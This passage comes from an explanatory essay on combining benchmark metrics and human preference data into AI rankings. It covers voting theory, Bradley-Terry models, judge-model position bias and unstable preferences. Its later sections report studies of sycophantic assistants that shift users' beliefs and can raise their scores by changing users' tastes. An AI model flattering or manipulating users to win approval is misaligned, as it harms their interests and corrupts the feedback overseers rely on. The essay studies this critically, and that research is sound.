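Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on a third. On world history, Claude 3 Opus came third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 came fifth. After the researchers added Llama 2, GPT-3.5 came fourth and Claude 3 Opus came fifth. Llama 2 was less accurate than all the others, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude 3 Opus's speed rank. Such additions reversed the order of two models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

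### Restrictions that restore a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics may never produce the combinations that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns of rankings for which majority voting gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. Two of them, single-peakedness and group separability, guarantee this only when the number of metrics is odd.

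Rankings are single-peaked if we can place the models along a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are from its top model in either direction. For example, if we arrange models by size, the smallest might rank first on speed and one of the larger ones first on accuracy. Rankings are group-separable if we can split any set of models into two groups such that every metric ranks one whole group above or below the other. This can happen when some models are both slower and less accurate than the rest. Rankings are distance-restricted, in the strictest version, if any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently.

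The researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, or 3,486 combinations. In 46.5% of these combinations, at least one of the three patterns held on all 57 subjects. Any one of the patterns guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking, but voting can also give one without them, so it worked more often than the patterns held. It gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

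However, the results depend heavily on which metrics are involved.

| Three metrics | Cases with single-peaked rankings | Cases with a consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics in this test differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one, so we would expect them to agree. The patterns are most common where the metrics are nearly identical, and the method of combining them matters least there. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets fitted one of the patterns, though 40 gave a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other model even though the full ranking contained a cycle.

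These figures describe metrics within a subject, so they don't show how often whole tasks would produce consistent rankings. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which should make rankings across tasks more consistent. But this is probably least true of the top systems, where the differences are small and buyers most need a ranking.

When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they suggest a shortlist of the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. Developers can then choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most to them. Reporting a shortlist seems more honest than giving each model a single score when the models beat one another in a cycle.

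Even a consistent majority ranking ignores how large each advantage is. Few users would agree with the result on formal logic, where GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were 0.17 bytes shorter, even though GPT-4 answered 25 more questions in every hundred correctly.

### When people disagree

Arrow's theorem applies equally to people, and developers combine people's preferences whenever they fit one rating or reward model to many users' choices. Suppose that 51% of users rank system A over B over C, and 49% rank B over C over A. If we collect equally many votes on each pair, a Bradley-Terry model gives these strengths, with A's set to 1:

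| System | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average | Bradley-Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 51% | 51% | 51% | 1.00 |
| B | 49% | | 100% | 74.5% | 2.04 |
| C | 49% | 0% | | 24.5% | 0.45 |

A beats each of its rivals, but B ranks first in the model. On Arena's scale, B would lead A by about 120 points, which implies that B wins 67% of their contests, when it actually wins 49%. If we remove C from the leaderboard, A leads B by 7 points.

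Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that whenever the data cover all pairs equally, a Bradley-Terry model ranks alternatives by their average share of the vote against the others. This voting rule is called the Borda count.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model adjusts the systems' strengths until each system's predicted average share of the vote equals its actual average share. A stronger system has a higher predicted share against every opponent, so the system with the highest actual average must get the highest strength.

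The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. In this example, A would overtake B only if the site showed A against B more than 24.5 times as often as it showed either of them against C. A platform that matches similar systems more often can therefore change the ranking even if people's preferences stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 49%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first with 51%.

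*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences amounts to a voting rule, whether or not its designers chose one. The Borda count is not obviously a bad choice, since in the example B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 49% of users. Suppose we could measure everyone's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1. If A's supporters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the others value B at 1 and A at 0, then B's average is 0.95 and A's is only 0.51. But if A's supporters instead value B at 0.1, and the others value A at 0.9, then A's average is 0.95 and B's is 0.54. Every user ranks the systems the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from the rankings alone whether A or B is better on average.

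Choosing the system that wins its contests doesn't always work either, because majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of users rank the systems A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, even though one can represent each user's. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three systems the same strength, so it predicts an even split in every contest instead of the actual two-thirds majority.

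### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly preference training can serve users on average. They define distortion as the highest average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained model, and take the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the highest possible average utility.

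They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output, and votes with some randomness:

P(user prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(x) − *u*(y))))

The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. With β = 5, a user who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99.3% of the time.

A strong preference then looks much like a moderate one. Suppose 30% of users value x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 70% value x at 0 and y at 0.2. With β = 5, the first group nearly always votes for x, and the second votes for y 73% of the time, so y wins with 51% of the vote. But the average utility of x is 0.30 and that of y is 0.14, so choosing y loses more than half of the possible welfare.

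If each user votes only once, nobody can detect the mistake. We would see the same votes if every user valued y about 0.01 more than x, and in that case y would be the better choice. With many votes from each user, we could estimate each person's utilities separately and avoid the problem.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. With β = 5, the exact bound is 2.5. Methods differ in how far their distortion can exceed this bound.

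| Method | Distortion when training can choose any outputs | Distortion when the model must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, or DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Developers normally keep the model close to its original behaviour to stop it from drifting into strange outputs. When they do, the distortion of standard methods can be unlimited for a given β if the two outputs in each comparison aren't drawn independently.

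Nash learning looks for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats in head-to-head votes. If 51% of users ranked A first and 49% ranked it last, Nash learning would always choose A. If the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, it would choose each output a third of the time. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, but it would still choose y in the example with the 30% minority, because y wins the vote.

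These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare real training loses. The result also assumes that utilities can be compared between people and that everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1, so the most a person can have at stake is the same for everyone. It does establish that when each user provides very little data, a large total amount of data can't make up for the lack of information about how strong their preferences are.

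### Whether groups rank systems differently

If users disagreed only because of careless errors, the errors would cancel out, and every large group of users would rank the systems the same way. So the agreement rate of about 73% among OpenAI's labelers doesn't show that different groups prefer different systems.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that builds a chatbot to help students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Most users have high incomes and prefer other information, so training on their answers makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need a grant to afford college.

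They also study a real conflict in a dataset from Anthropic. Some raters had instructions to choose the more helpful and honest reply, and others to choose the reply that didn't go along with a harmful request. A reward model trained on the combined data must give each reply a single score, even when the two instructions favour opposite replies. But the conflict came from the instructions, so it isn't evidence that groups of users want different things.

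Such differences could decide a ranking. Suppose that 70% of programmers prefer A to B, while 60% of other users prefer B to A. A wins the overall vote only if programmers cast more than a third of the votes. On a leaderboard with open voting, the ranking would then depend on who happened to vote. Separate ratings for each group would show whether this happens, and neither the Pell Grant example nor the Anthropic data can replace them.

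### Weights

One answer to these problems is to choose the weights openly. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes finding them with conjoint analysis, a survey method from market research. People choose between hypothetical systems that differ in attributes such as accuracy, speed and how easy they are to interpret. A statistician then uses their choices to estimate how much utility each level of each attribute adds. The benchmark weights its metrics using these estimates, and a further set of weights determines how much each group of people counts.

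The proposal is purely theoretical, and one step needs correcting. Waggoner measures a metric's importance by adding up the utilities of all its levels, but the zero point of these utilities is arbitrary. If slow, medium and fast replies have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the sum is 3. If we set medium at zero instead, the utilities become −1, 0 and 1, and the sum is 0, though nobody's preferences have changed. The difference between the best and worst levels would be a better measure, because it is 2 in both cases.

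Waggoner also allows several formulas for turning utilities into weights. If one metric has a utility of 2 and another 1, their weights could be in a ratio of 2 to 1, 2.7 to 1 or 1.2 to 1, depending on the formula. Only a formula that preserves the trade-offs people made in the survey would give a score that ranks systems as they do. The survey model is also additive, so it would misrepresent the programmer's preferences unless it included a term for the combination of working code and good documentation.

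Haupt and colleagues base weights on survey data. In an earlier study, 1,500 workers said how much they wanted AI to automate various work tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. Haupt and colleagues used a judge model to match benchmark questions to kinds of work, and gave more weight to questions related to work that people wanted help with. Their full method also adjusts the weights for how developers would respond to them. They found that very few questions in a widely used set related to such work, and that maths questions were especially unlikely to.

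This is good evidence against treating all the questions as equally valuable to workers, but weaker evidence for any particular set of weights. A worker's wish to automate invoices, for example, doesn't show how much a correct answer to a given exam question is worth. Haupt and colleagues also acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, students, scientific users and the safety of everyone else.

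Choosing weights for people also means deciding how to treat those whom a system serves badly. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how a developer should divide a limited budget for human feedback. They show that maximising how accurately the training data represent people's preferences on average can leave one group's minimum needs unmet, even when the budget could have met everyone's. They prove that whenever it is possible to meet every group's needs, some set of weights on the groups does so.

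When combining people's utilities into one score, developers can also give extra weight to whoever is worst off, using the same family of averages that runs from the arithmetic mean to the minimum. Suppose System A gives two equally large groups utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, while System B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. A has the higher arithmetic mean (0.55 against 0.50), but B has the higher geometric mean (0.49 against 0.42). Surveying the groups' preferences can't settle which average to use, because that is a decision about fairness between them.

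### Separate scores and personalisation

A developer or leaderboard can also publish a separate score for each task or group and let readers combine them. If one system comes first on every score, readers don't need weights to pick the winner. Otherwise, they can apply their own weights. Readers can also see which groups a system serves badly.

Separate scores are less precise, however. With 10,000 votes on a pair of systems, the standard error of an evenly split vote is 0.5 percentage points. If we divide those votes among 25 equal groups, the standard error within each group rises to 2.5 points, which is too large to detect a 51–49 split. Someone also has to decide which groups to report, and a group such as "programmers" may contain as much disagreement as the whole population.

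Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect disagreement without knowing the groups. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range can mean people disagree about the reply. On the Anthropic data, the method identified replies on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Marking down replies with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

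If everyone has to use the same system, someone still has to choose it, even with separate scores. Personalisation avoids that choice by giving each user a model or a style of reply that suits them. In the example of the three groups whose votes form a cycle, each group could have its favourite, whereas a single system would give at most a third of users theirs.

But a developer rarely has enough comparisons from one person to learn their preferences well. Ding and colleagues use a language model to predict each person's choices from a profile, and collect human feedback where it seems most useful. With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, they got 75–86% of the improvement in predicting people's preferences that labelling every comparison would have given. The preferences in that test were synthetic, though, so real users may be harder to predict. Such predictions are also more accurate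 for some people than for others, so personalisation may work worst for people with unusual preferences.

Personalisation also can't settle questions that affect other people. If a user wants a chatbot that always takes their side in quarrels with their sister, giving them one satisfies their preference but disadvantages her. A personal score still has to combine tasks, and adding separate marks for code and documentation would misrank systems for the programmer even if the score used only their own preferences.

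## Whether preferences are stable enough to be measured

A score built for a single user still assumes that the user's preferences stay the same long enough to be measured. A user may prefer reply A to reply B today, but one number per reply can represent that preference only if the user would still choose A when asked again, when the replies are presented differently, when other options are offered, at a later time, and after using the system. Each kind of instability affects a score differently.

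| What changes | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, we just ask again | The user picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday for no particular reason | Noise, which averages out with more votes |
| Presentation | The user picks whichever reply comes second | The score partly measures the presentation, however many votes we collect |
| Other options | The user picks A over B, but B when C is also on offer | No fixed number per reply fits, so the ranking depends on what else is in the comparison |
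| Time | The user comes to prefer shorter replies | The score goes out of date |
| Contact with the system | Months of flattery make the user want more of it | A system can gain points by changing its users |

Real data seldom separate random variation neatly from a change of taste, because both can affect answers to questions asked three days apart.

### Asking again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT requests, where one reply drew on stored facts about the person and the other didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it only slightly better. With so few judgments, the true overall rate could easily be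 ten points higher or lower.

People's judgements vary even when no preference is involved. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two replies were. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, they gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases. They also gave the top score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical replies, so inattention probably explains little of the variation.

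A rater's inconsistency limits how well any score can predict their verdicts. Suppose a rater has a settled preference on every pair but makes random slips, so that each verdict matches the preference with probability *q*. Two independent verdicts on a pair agree if both are right or both are wrong:

repeat agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If repeat agreement is 80%, *q* is 88.7%. A perfect score always picks the reply that the rater really prefers, so it matches a single verdict only 88.7% of the time. This limit is known as a noise ceiling. For any repeat agreement *r* of at least 50%:

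ceiling = (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2

The ceiling limits how well a score can match a rater's single verdicts, but it doesn't limit how well the score can match the preference behind them. If the rater judged each pair five times, the majority verdict would match their preference 98.8% of the time.

The formula assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair. If the rater is instead certain about 60% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, repeat agreement is again 80%, but the ceiling is also 80%, because no score can predict a random choice more than half the time on average. As long as errors are independent, a repeat agreement of 80% therefore implies a ceiling between 80% and 88.7%.

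With the 68% agreement rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the formula gives a ceiling of 80%. For choices in which people called one reply much better, the ceiling is 84.6%, and the paper's reward model predicted 72.8% correctly. More than half of the model's errors on these choices may therefore come from the raters. This estimate is rough, partly because participants could also switch to "about the same", which counted as a disagreement.

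### Errors that do not average out

The noise ceiling can be badly wrong when errors are systematic. Suppose a rater judges 60% of pairs on their merits and always picks the second reply in the other 40%, even though a more careful reading would reveal a preference. If the order is random, the rater's verdicts match their preferences 80% of the time.

If we repeat every pair in the same order, this rater agrees with themselves every time, and the formula gives a ceiling of 100%. If we reverse the order, agreement falls to 60% and the formula gives 72.4%. A perfect measure of the rater's preferences would achieve 80%, so the first figure is too high and the second too low. A model given both the order of the replies and the rater's preferences could predict every verdict, but its extra accuracy would come from predicting the bias.

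Many judge models are biased by the order in which they see two answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot replies, ran eight judge models on the same pairs in both orders. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent after the swap, and the rate for the most consistent judge was 24.4%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which used 1,120 pairs of answers, the rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B.

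Whether a judge favours the first or second answer can depend on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at cases where swapping the order changed which answer a judge favoured. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever answer came second in 87% of 908 such cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 83% of 329. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make position bias worse on another.

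Stronger judges tend to show less position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from an even split between the two positions by only 0.2 percentage points. Of the three reasoning models they predicted would stay below 5 points, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8. Opposite biases on different questions can cancel out in the overall figure. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini had no statistically significant lean overall, yet order significantly affected its verdicts on 24 of the 29 questions.

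A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the options isn't always guessing. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to tell a sound machine-learning study from a version with a planted flaw, showing each pair in both orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound version in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw 92% of the time. The model could recognise the flaw, but its verdict still depended on which version came first.

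Developers can cancel a simple order bias by running every comparison in both orders. Wording effects are harder to cancel because a phrasing has no single opposite. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people's ratings of how harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

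In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same exchange (a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply) at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PRISM's raters often saw several replies side by side, so the other replies may have influenced these ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues think the person more likely had no real preference about the greeting but had to give a number anyway.

They also argue that inconsistency among the harm raters skews the results. The more consistent half rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The scale may explain part of the gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Excluding any large group of raters would also reverse some verdicts. But if the link between consistency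 and harm ratings is real, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people won't remove the skew.

The damage also depends on which comparisons are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing 30% of them. When Wu reversed the clearest comparisons, the smaller of two reward models switched its ranking of 23% of pairs. Reversing the closest comparisons raised this to 40%, nearly as high as the 44% that resulted from reversing half of all comparisons at random. Raters are probably easiest to influence on close comparisons, so an average error rate may understate the harm.

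### Choosing and pricing

Asking for a different kind of answer can also reverse a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Participants chose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize. Later they priced each bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of $4 over a 20% chance of $20, but then ask for more money to give up the 20% chance.

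Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards. If they adjust too little, they overprice the bet with the bigger prize. When they choose between two bets, they have no reason to start from the prize. The experiments used both buying and selling prices, and paid participants either through real bets or by the hour. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

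If the amounts people say they would pay can contradict their choices, a score based on willingness to pay may rank outputs differently from a score based on choices. Whitfill and Slocum avoid direct contradictions within a pair of replies, because their raters first pick the better reply and then say how much the improvement is worth. But those amounts could still depend on the number a rater starts from.

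A rater's fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence of a settled preference. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot replies and then justify each choice. On 200 occasions, the justification page secretly showed the reply that the person had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of the time, and many praised details of the reply they had turned down. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, since the page showed only one reply, without a label, and people may not have remembered two unfamiliar texts.

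### Cycles in people's choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cyclic preferences with five bets. They ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the chance of winning rising slightly as the prize fell. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as a sector of a disc.

Tversky expected some people to choose the bet with the bigger prize when the chances of winning were close, but the bet with the better chance when the difference was large. This rule is reasonable, but it produces cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, he invited back the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. They judged every pair of bets 20 times over five weekly sessions.

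One participant chose the $5.00 bet over the $4.75 bet 75% of the time, and chose the bigger prize 80% to 85% of the time at each of the other steps down to $4.00. Yet the same participant chose the $4.00 bet over the $5.00 bet 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them the result was statistically significant by Tversky's test.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reply that a cycle in majority choices doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are cyclic. They describe an adviser who always picks the nearest of three meeting places. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so the order of the places by distance changes with the day. Her preferences are transitive every day, but over many meetings she picks the alumni centre over the library, the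 library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three.

This theory can still be tested. If someone picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, then both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time. Someone who is transitive at every moment must therefore pick x over z at least 80% of the time. In general:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

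Tversky's participant with the 85% reversal exceeds this limit. They chose the $5.00 bet over the $4.25 bet 45% of the time, the $4.25 bet over the $4.00 bet 85% of the time, and the $5.00 bet over the $4.00 bet 15% of the time, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily explain the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one such limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

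They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and three sets of bets, and again only one person broke the limits significantly. Their test is reasonably sensitive, since it detected 76.6% of 1,000 simulated violations. But they drew those violations at random, so the figure doesn't show how well the test would detect the pattern Tversky predicted. Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of Tversky's task in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and report that early ones supported him, while later research cast doubt on the evidence.

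Regenwetter and colleagues make the stronger argument, but their account doesn't justify using a single score. No single utility function describes the adviser's preferences for the whole week, though one does for each day. Her choices form the same cycle as the votes of the three equal groups in the previous section, so a Bradley-Terry model would again rate all three options equally, which is wrong on every day she teaches. A score could represent her preferences only if it took account of where she was teaching.

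Judge models can also produce cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare the answers of three systems at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4–8% of the instructions, most often when the three systems were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21–23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Both judges are old, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer cycles with a stronger judge.

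When Xu and colleagues averaged verdicts over all the instructions and both orders, they found no cycles between whole systems. But the ranking still changed with the choice of baseline, the system against which the judge compared all the others. They recommend comparing every pair of systems instead. Another solution is to have the judge score each answer separately, because numbers can't form a cycle. This guarantees a consistent ranking, but the ranking may still not reflect anyone's preferences.

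### Whose tastes, at which date

Few studies ask people to judge the same AI outputs months apart. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated a set of images twice, six months apart. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most changes were to a neighbouring mark. With only one rater and one repeat, we can't tell whether the rater's taste changed or their ratings simply varied.

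When preferences change, even a perfect measure of them can give two answers about which system is better. Suppose a user worked with Larch last year (80 on coding, 40 on translation) and with Maple this year (60 and 58). The user gave coding 60% of the weight last year but gives it only 30% now.

| | Larch | Maple | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's tastes | 64 | 59.2 | 7.5% worse |
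| This year's tastes | 52 | 58.6 | 12.7% better |

Both rows are correct. The 8.4% fall from last year's system by last year's tastes (64) to this year's system by this year's tastes (58.6) doesn't show that the user is worse off. We could double all of this year's utilities without changing any of the user's present preferences, and the fall would become a rise of 83%.

In 1968, the economists Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell made this point about the cost of living. They argued that a price index should measure how much money someone with today's tastes would need at today's prices to be as well off as they would be with yesterday's income and prices, rather than compare a person's satisfaction before and after their tastes change. Anyone making a comparison has to state whose tastes it uses and from which date.

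In 2020, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein proposed instead letting each product's appeal change over time and inferring the changes from shifts in spending that prices don't explain. To make the years comparable, they assume that products' appeal stays constant on average. The index depends heavily on this assumption. If users came to like every AI service twice as much, spending patterns might not change, and the index would not reflect the increase.

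In 2023, David Baqaee and Ariel Burstein returned to using a single fixed set of tastes. To compare two years by the later year's tastes, they need to know how people with those tastes would have spent at the earlier year's prices. Nobody observed that spending, so they have to estimate it from how readily people switch between products. An index that links one year to the next through observed spending uses tastes that change from year to year, so it may not measure anyone's welfare.

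Changes in voters' tastes can distort leaderboards that pool votes from different years. Suppose voters compared systems A and B in 2024, and B and C in 2026. If tastes changed in between, the calculated gap between A and C reflects neither year's tastes. A leaderboard could avoid this by using only recent votes, or by having today's voters compare old systems with new ones.

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as stable and look for other explanations when behaviour changes. On their account, people who listen to a lot of music become better at appreciating it, while their taste for it stays the same. Similarly, a programmer who used to want long explanations and now wants only the code may have wanted working software all along, and has since learned to read code without help.

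If Stigler and Becker are right, a score could stay valid if it measured what replies do for users and accounted for their skills. But their approach can explain almost any change after the fact. To test it, we would need to measure skill independently and check whether people with equal skill make the same choices. A score for the style of replies would go out of date as users learned, even if their deeper preferences never changed.

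### When choices conflict

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking options using only the part of people's choices that never conflicts. Under their rule, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, under any of the conditions treated as relevant. The rule ranks reply A above reply C if a rater always picks A over C, but it leaves A and B unranked if the rater's pick changes with the order in which they are shown.

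This produces a partial ranking without cycles, which might take several utility functions to represent, as with the user who couldn't decide how much accuracy should count. It also solves the problem of the bets. If someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other, we can't tell from their choices and prices which is better for them.

The proposal is cautious, but a single error can undo a ranking. If a rater chooses A over B 999 times and chooses B once by mistake, the rater no longer has a ranking of the two, so in practice we need to allow some errors. We also have to decide which conditions count. We might reasonably ignore choices made by people who misread the question, but it's less obvious whether to ignore choices made late at night.

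Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan suggested in 2022 that such conflicts arise because people have both impulsive and considered preferences. Someone may finish a bowl of crisps because it is in front of them and still wish that nobody had put it there. In the researchers' model, impulses can keep users on a platform they would, on reflection, rather leave. Long sessions may therefore mean that the content is valuable or only that it is hard to stop consuming.

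A quality score based on clicks and time spent may measure users' impulses well but their considered preferences badly, and collecting more of the same data won't fix this. Asking users the next day whether they were glad they had a conversation would better measure what they want on reflection. But their answers would be less useful if the conversation had changed what they wanted.

### Preferences that the system changes

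Suppose a user can choose between a candid assistant and a flattering one, and that months of flattery would change their tastes. The numbers are utilities.

| | Candid assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes before using either | 6 | 4 |
| Tastes after months of candour | 6 | 4 |
| Tastes after months of flattery | 3 | 8 |

The candid assistant is better by the user's original tastes, but the flattering one is better by the tastes that flattery produces. If users of the candid assistant rate it 6 and users of the flattering one rate it 8, the difference is meaningless because the ratings come from different utility functions.

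Always scoring a system by its users' original tastes would stop it from gaining points by changing them. But it would also give no credit to a tutor who teaches someone to enjoy difficult novels. Micah Carroll and colleagues formalised this problem in 2024 and compared eight possible goals for an AI system that can influence what people want. They found that each goal either could encourage undesirable influence or was too cautious. Telling good influence from bad seems to require a judgement about which changes are good for people, and that judgement can't be based on their preferences alone.

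The sycophancy experiments described at the start show that flattery can change what people believe and intend. Cheng and colleagues also found that people credited the flattering chatbot with more integrity and competence. These were answers to a questionnaire rather than impulsive clicks, so we can't assume that people would like flattery less if they reflected for a moment.

Knowing about the flattery may not stop it from influencing people either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used similar measures and found that warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not its influence on them.

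More flattery doesn't always make users like an assistant more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), each participant used one of four versions of an assistant for everyday tasks: objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The ordinary version had the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective version. Participants also found the objective version the least respectful.

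The number of messages per discussion hardly varied, from 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic version to 3.57 with the objective one, so a developer who counted only messages would have missed the difference in satisfaction. Users of the objective version had about five times the odds of becoming less confident (plausible range about 2 to 14). Losing confidence is unpleasant, but it can be good for users who were wrong.

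*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies, from critical to extremely flattering, about personal and work conflicts. Ratings of qualities such as warmth generally rose from critical to neutral or mildly affirming replies, then fell for the most flattering ones. The fall was smaller in some of the personal conflicts. Together, the two studies suggest that users like some validation but dislike obvious flattery, and that ordinary assistants may already give close to the amount of validation people like best.

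None of these results shows that flattery changes which replies people prefer later. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to a candid or a flattering assistant for several weeks, then have both groups compare the same new pairs of replies. If the flattering assistant's users chose flattering replies more often, the assistant would have changed the preferences the score was meant to measure.

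## How well current scores agree with what people choose

To test whether a score tracks preferences, we compare it with a target, such as people's choices between two outputs, a professional's decision to accept a piece of work, or the number of people who still use a product after a month. The usual tests are:

- Pairwise agreement: the share of comparisons in which the score favours the output a person chose. If there are no ties, coin tosses would agree half the time.
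- Rank correlation: how closely two whole rankings match. Kendall's τ, for example, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If 75% of pairs are in the same order and 25% in opposite orders, τ is 0.5.
- Direction over past experiments: whether changes that raised the score also raised the target.

A metric can agree with people on most individual outputs and still rank two systems in the wrong order. If people prefer system B's output to system A's in 53 of 100 comparisons, a metric that matches 90 of their choices will rank A first, 57 to 43, if its ten errors all favour A. A metric that matches only 70 choices will still rank B first, 53 to 47, if it makes 15 errors in each direction.

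In *Favi-Score*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024) use "favouritism" to mean errors that lean towards one system. They found some in every metric they tested on chatbots, summaries and translations. COMET-22, then a well-established metric for machine translation, gave the same result as expert raters for only 61.1% of the possible pairs of nine translation sources. The experts put a human translation joint first, but COMET-22 ranked it much lower.

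A metric can also rank two systems correctly but overstate the gap between them. The experts judged one system better than another on 24.1% of texts and worse on 18.6%, with ties on the rest. COMET-22, which rarely gave ties, scored the same system higher on 57.5% of texts and lower on 42.2%. That gave the system a lead of 15.3 percentage points, compared with 5.5 in the experts' judgments.

### Sensitivity and direction

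Developers often use a score because the target changes too little to measure. Suppose half of a service's users come back each day, and an improvement would raise that share by 0.1 percentage points. The developer would need about 4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A measure that responds more strongly would require far fewer users, but it might respond to something other than the target.

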